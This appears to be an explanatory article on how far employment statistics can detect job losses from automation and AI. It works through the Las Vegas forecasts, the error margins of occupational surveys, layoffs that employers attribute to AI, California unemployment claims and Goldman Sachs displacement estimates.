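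They were no guide to which countries would grow more slowly. The OECD found that countries with higher average risk in 2012 did not have weaker job growth afterwards. It suggests that automation may have raised productivity, lowered prices and so increased demand. But the effect may simply have been too small to see. If one country had 10 percentage points more of its jobs in the riskier half than another, the difference between 6% and 18% implies that its employment would grow more slowly by

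0.10 × (18 − 6) = 1.2 percentage points.

Growth in the 21 countries ranged from −2% to 29%, so other causes could easily have hidden a gap of 1.2 points. For the same reason, scores that correctly identify which occupations will grow slowly may be little help in predicting which cities will.

### The 2017 forecast for Las Vegas

In 2017, a research institute at the University of Redlands in California estimated that machines could take over about 65% of jobs in Las Vegas, the highest share of any large US city. The institute used data from Frey and Osborne's study, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Automation is a bigger threat to inland California workers, study finds* (2019).

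CNN's *Robots could kill many Las Vegas jobs* (2018) reported that employers could technically automate about 36,000 of the city's 39,000 retail sales jobs by 2035. That number almost certainly comes from multiplying 39,000 by 0.92, which gives 35,880. This calculation treats Frey and Osborne's 92% probability that machines could do a retail salesperson's work as the share of retail sales jobs that could be automated.

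News reports gave different end dates. Nextgov's *The Parts of America Most Susceptible to Automation* (2017) gave 2025, while the University of Redlands uses 2035. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Robots are coming after Las Vegas jobs, experts say* (2017) quoted Johannes Moenius, the institute's director, as saying "the next 15, 20 years", which means 2032 to 2037.

Employment in Las Vegas has probably risen since 2017. According to Nevada Workforce's *Las Vegas MSA Economic Summary*, 1,166,919 residents of the metropolitan area had jobs in September 2026, about 2% fewer than the record high, so employment cannot have fallen by more than about 2% since 2017. USAFacts' *How many jobs were added in Las Vegas, NV area last month?* gives an average gain of 2,900 jobs a month over the five years to September 2026, though part of that was recovery from the pandemic.

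If 65% of the city's jobs were going to disappear at a steady pace between 2017 and 2035, about a third of all its jobs would have been gone by 2026. Employment records clearly show that this hasn't happened. An equally large loss could still begin in 2030, since that forecast implies no decline yet. Until a forecast's end date passes, the records can disprove only versions in which the losses come early.

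Moenius estimated what machines could do, so employment records can't be used to test his estimate either. "Just because a job is automatable, doesn't mean that it will be automated," he told KNPR, a local radio station, in 2017. To check his estimate, someone would have to study what machines can do in a hotel kitchen or at a card table.

A city's growth can also hide job losses. Las Vegas had 374,600 payroll jobs in 1990, according to FRED's *All Employees*, a series published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, and 1,197,100 in October 2026, according to the current version of the series. Because the total more than tripled, automation could have eliminated tens of thousands of jobs without making it fall. To measure that effect, a researcher would need to estimate how many jobs the city would have had without automation.

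Comparing job figures from different sources can make it look as if jobs were lost when they weren't. The Nevada Independent wrote that Las Vegas had 1.3 million jobs in 2018. The October 2026 payroll figure is about 100,000 lower, but the earlier number presumably includes self-employed people, whom payroll counts leave out.

The unemployment rate is also a poor guide to job losses. In Las Vegas, it fell from 5.7% to 4.8% in the year to September 2026 because the labour force shrank by 12,164, even though 660 fewer residents had jobs.

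### How small a change the records can detect

Employers must report their headcounts for unemployment insurance, so counts of a city's total payroll jobs are fairly reliable. Counts by occupation are less precise because they come from a sample of employers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes a *relative standard error* for these counts, which is the typical size of the sampling error as a percentage of the estimate.

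Suppose the survey finds 200 bank tellers in a small metropolitan area, with a relative standard error of 15%, or 30 jobs. A few years later, a new survey with a separate sample has the same standard error. The standard error of the *difference* between the two counts is

√(30² + 30²) ≈ 42 jobs.

By the usual 95% standard, a difference has to exceed 1.96 × 42 ≈ 83 jobs, or 42% of the area's tellers, before a researcher can rule out chance. A 39% decline, the national figure since 2010, would be only 78 jobs and would not be statistically significant.

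The 15% is invented, but a reader can replace it with the published error for a real occupation and city.

| Relative standard error | Smallest significant change, out of 200 jobs |
|---|---|
| 5% | 28 (14%) |
| 10% | 55 (28%) |
| 15% | 83 (42%) |
| 25% | 139 (69%) |

Even these thresholds are too low for reliable detection. If the true decline were exactly 83 jobs, the survey would show a statistically significant change only about half the time. The decline would have to be about 119 jobs for the survey to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

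The survey is also slow to show a sudden change. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the counts for May 2025 combine six rounds of data, from November 2022 to May 2025. If employers had cut an occupation's share of their staff by 30% in early 2025, only the last round would have reflected the cut, and the published count would have fallen by roughly 5%. Estimates from two consecutive years share four of their six rounds, so comparing them shows little about the latest year.

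About 704,000 of 8.8 million establishments responded to the survey, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. For each of the others, the bureau estimates the mix of occupations from up to ten similar employers that did respond. It takes location into account, but a small city may not have enough similar employers. If the city's banks had replaced their tellers unusually early, the estimate could still reflect staffing at banks elsewhere.

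Household surveys are even less precise for small places. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the share of US adults working or looking for work must change by at least 0.36 percentage points in a year for the change to be statistically significant. In a metropolitan area with 1/400 of the national sample, the error would be about √400 = 20 times as large, so the threshold would be around 7 points. The national share fell by 0.62 points between March 2025 and March 2026, but 0.4 points of that came from updated population figures, and the rest was too small to be significant.

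Local job totals are revised as more reports arrive, and they also depend on seasonal adjustment. USAFacts reports that Las Vegas gained 1,500 jobs in September 2026. FRED's unadjusted figures show a gain of 7,400 in the same month, presumably because hiring normally picks up in autumn.

Changes in occupation codes can look like job losses. The government revised its codes for data from 2010 onwards and again from 2019. Handel's tables show 250,300 computer programmers in 2018 and 213,900 in 2019, a 15% fall in the year the codes changed. Some programmers may really have lost their jobs that year, but the totals do not show how many.

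A worker's occupation code can also change when their duties change. The bureau tells employers to classify someone who does the work of two occupations under the one that requires more skill. If a bank gives its tellers some of a loan officer's duties, it may start reporting them as loan officers, which lowers the count of tellers even if no one has left the bank.

### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

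Company announcements seem to measure job losses from AI more directly. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) cites a count by the bank Goldman Sachs of about 1,200 layoffs attributed to AI in October 2026 and 208,000 since May 2023. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that US employers laid off 1.6 million people in September 2026. The October count is less than 0.1% of a typical month's layoffs.

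The true number could be lower or higher. A company that hired too many people during the pandemic may prefer to tell investors that AI has made those workers unnecessary. Another may use AI to get by with fewer people and never mention it.

Slower hiring produces no layoff notice. A company can shrink by not replacing people who leave, as banks could with their tellers.

The national figures fit this pattern. Lichtenberg reports that new claims for unemployment benefits averaged 195,000 a week in early November 2026, the lowest four-week average on record, while hiring was weak. But weak hiring has many possible causes, and employers do not have to explain why they never advertised a job.

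### California's unemployment claims

The California Policy Lab, a research institute at the University of California, sorts new claims for unemployment benefits by how exposed each person's last occupation was to AI. *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) reports no statewide surge in these claims from highly exposed occupations between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and May 2026. These occupations accounted for 27.8% of claims in 2017–2019 and 30.3% in 2023–2025, a difference the researchers do not consider statistically significant.

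In the San Francisco Bay Area, unemployment claims from highly exposed occupations rose by more than 50% after ChatGPT's release and stayed high compared with the rest of the state. Across California, monthly claims from highly exposed workers with a bachelor's degree rose from about 13,000 to more than 22,000 in July 2023, and were still about 16,000 in May 2026.

These figures count people whose work AI *could* affect, so they do not show that AI caused the layoffs. In 2023, technology companies were also cutting staff after a pandemic hiring boom. The average exposure of Bay Area claimants began to rise several months before ChatGPT's release, so AI chatbots cannot have caused the start of that rise. Hyman and colleagues argue that the end of the hiring boom is a less convincing explanation for why claims were still high in 2026. That is reasonable, but high interest rates or a weak technology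 industry could also have kept claims high.

Hyman and colleagues tested whether the tracker detects AI-related layoffs by looking at six large employers that had publicly attributed mass layoffs to AI. Claims from these employers' staff had been steady at around 100 a week, then jumped in the week of the layoffs, especially among highly exposed workers. This shows that the tracker can detect a large layoff soon after it happens, but not that it can identify the cause. A software company that dismissed its programmers after losing a big contract would produce the same jump.

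The tracker could also miss a small effect. The California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026) reports about 49,800 claims from highly exposed occupations in October 2026. That was 1.3% fewer than the month before, a change within the normal range, so an extra 500 claims a month because of AI, about 1% of the total, would not stand out. The number of "highly exposed" claims also depends on how exposure is measured. It was 64,500 when the California Policy Lab based exposure on how people use the AI assistant Claude.

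The claims figures leave out many people who lose work, including the self-employed, those who find another job quickly and those who have not worked long enough to qualify. Claimants also choose their own occupation from a list, according to the California Employment Development Department's *AI and the Labor Market*, and the tracker assigns them to the region where they live, not where they worked. The Bay Area's rise in claims is consistent with AI eliminating jobs first where companies adopt it first, but a slump in the technology industry would produce much the same pattern.

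### Young workers and the national totals

National studies also seem to conflict. Hyman and colleagues cite two from 2025, by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen and by Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum, which found that after ChatGPT's release, companies' entry-level employment fell disproportionately in white-collar occupations exposed to AI. They also cite a Yale Budget Lab study that found no significant trend in the AI exposure of unemployed Americans, and a Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard that found companies that adopted AI did not significantly change their employment.

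Both sets of findings could be right. If young people in exposed occupations hold 2% of all jobs and a tenth of those jobs disappear, total employment falls by only 0.2%. Slower hiring reduces a company's headcount, but the graduates it would have hired may take other work or stay at university, so they may never count as unemployed. Few of them would qualify for unemployment benefits, which may be why there is no unusual rise in claims from young people in the California data.

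More recent evidence suggests that job losses are spreading but still limited to part of the economy. Goldman's analysts wrote in August 2026 that the effects on hiring were clearly visible but "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers", according to Wilkins. By late October, a Goldman memo described effects outside the technology industry, in finance, telecommunications and administrative services. A city with many employers in these industries could have serious job losses before they show up in the national totals.

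### Why layoffs may wait for a recession

In October 2026, Goldman economist Joseph Briggs estimated that AI could displace up to 9% of US workers and that slower hiring could reduce employment by another 3%. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, reports that the estimate assumes AI will eventually raise productivity by 15%. In August 2025, Briggs and his colleague Sarah Dong made the same assumption and estimated that 6–7% of workers could be displaced, with a range of 3–14%, which includes the new figure.

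The wording has also changed. In June 2026, Briggs described the 9% as workers who would be "reallocated to new positions", which implies that they will find other work. The October note calls them displaced and so leaves open whether they will.

Briggs argues that most job losses from automation may come during recessions. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, held steady while the economy grew but dropped in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and never fully recovered. Briggs also studied 25 occupations that earlier technologies had disrupted. Employment in those occupations fell by an extra 4% over five years for each percentage point that national unemployment rose. Some of that drop may be unrelated to technology, since most occupations lose jobs in a recession. The lack of a full recovery afterwards is better evidence that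 companies used recessions to make lasting changes.

Bank tellers don't fit this pattern well, because their number fell steadily between 2010 and 2018, while the economy was growing. Employers in occupations with lower turnover may have more reason to wait for a downturn.

A forecast can be right about a city's total job losses but wrong about when they happen. For example, AI might displace 9,000 of a city's 100,000 workers over ten years, with 6,000 of them losing their jobs during a two-year recession.

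| | Spread evenly | Concentrated in the recession |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the two recession years | 900 | 3,000 |
| Each of the other eight years | 900 | 375 |

A forecaster who spread the losses evenly across the years would be wrong every year. In the first few years of growth, the estimate would be more than double the actual losses, and officials might scale back retraining just before they needed it. In the recession, more than three times as many people would need help as the city had planned for.

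Recessions also hit some cities much harder than others. Unemployment in Las Vegas reached 34.0% when its casinos closed during the pandemic. If Briggs's national relationship held for cities, exposed occupations would shrink by an extra 8% where unemployment rose by two points and an extra 24% where it rose by six.

Goldman expects one more year of low hiring and few layoffs and does not forecast a recession for 2027, according to Lichtenberg. The lack of layoffs so far fits both Briggs's argument and the view of the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that AI is a "normal technology". Narayanan expects people to spend more time checking and supervising as AI takes over the core of their work. A recession would test the two views better, but it would also make AI's effect harder to measure, because employers would also be cutting jobs for lack of customers.
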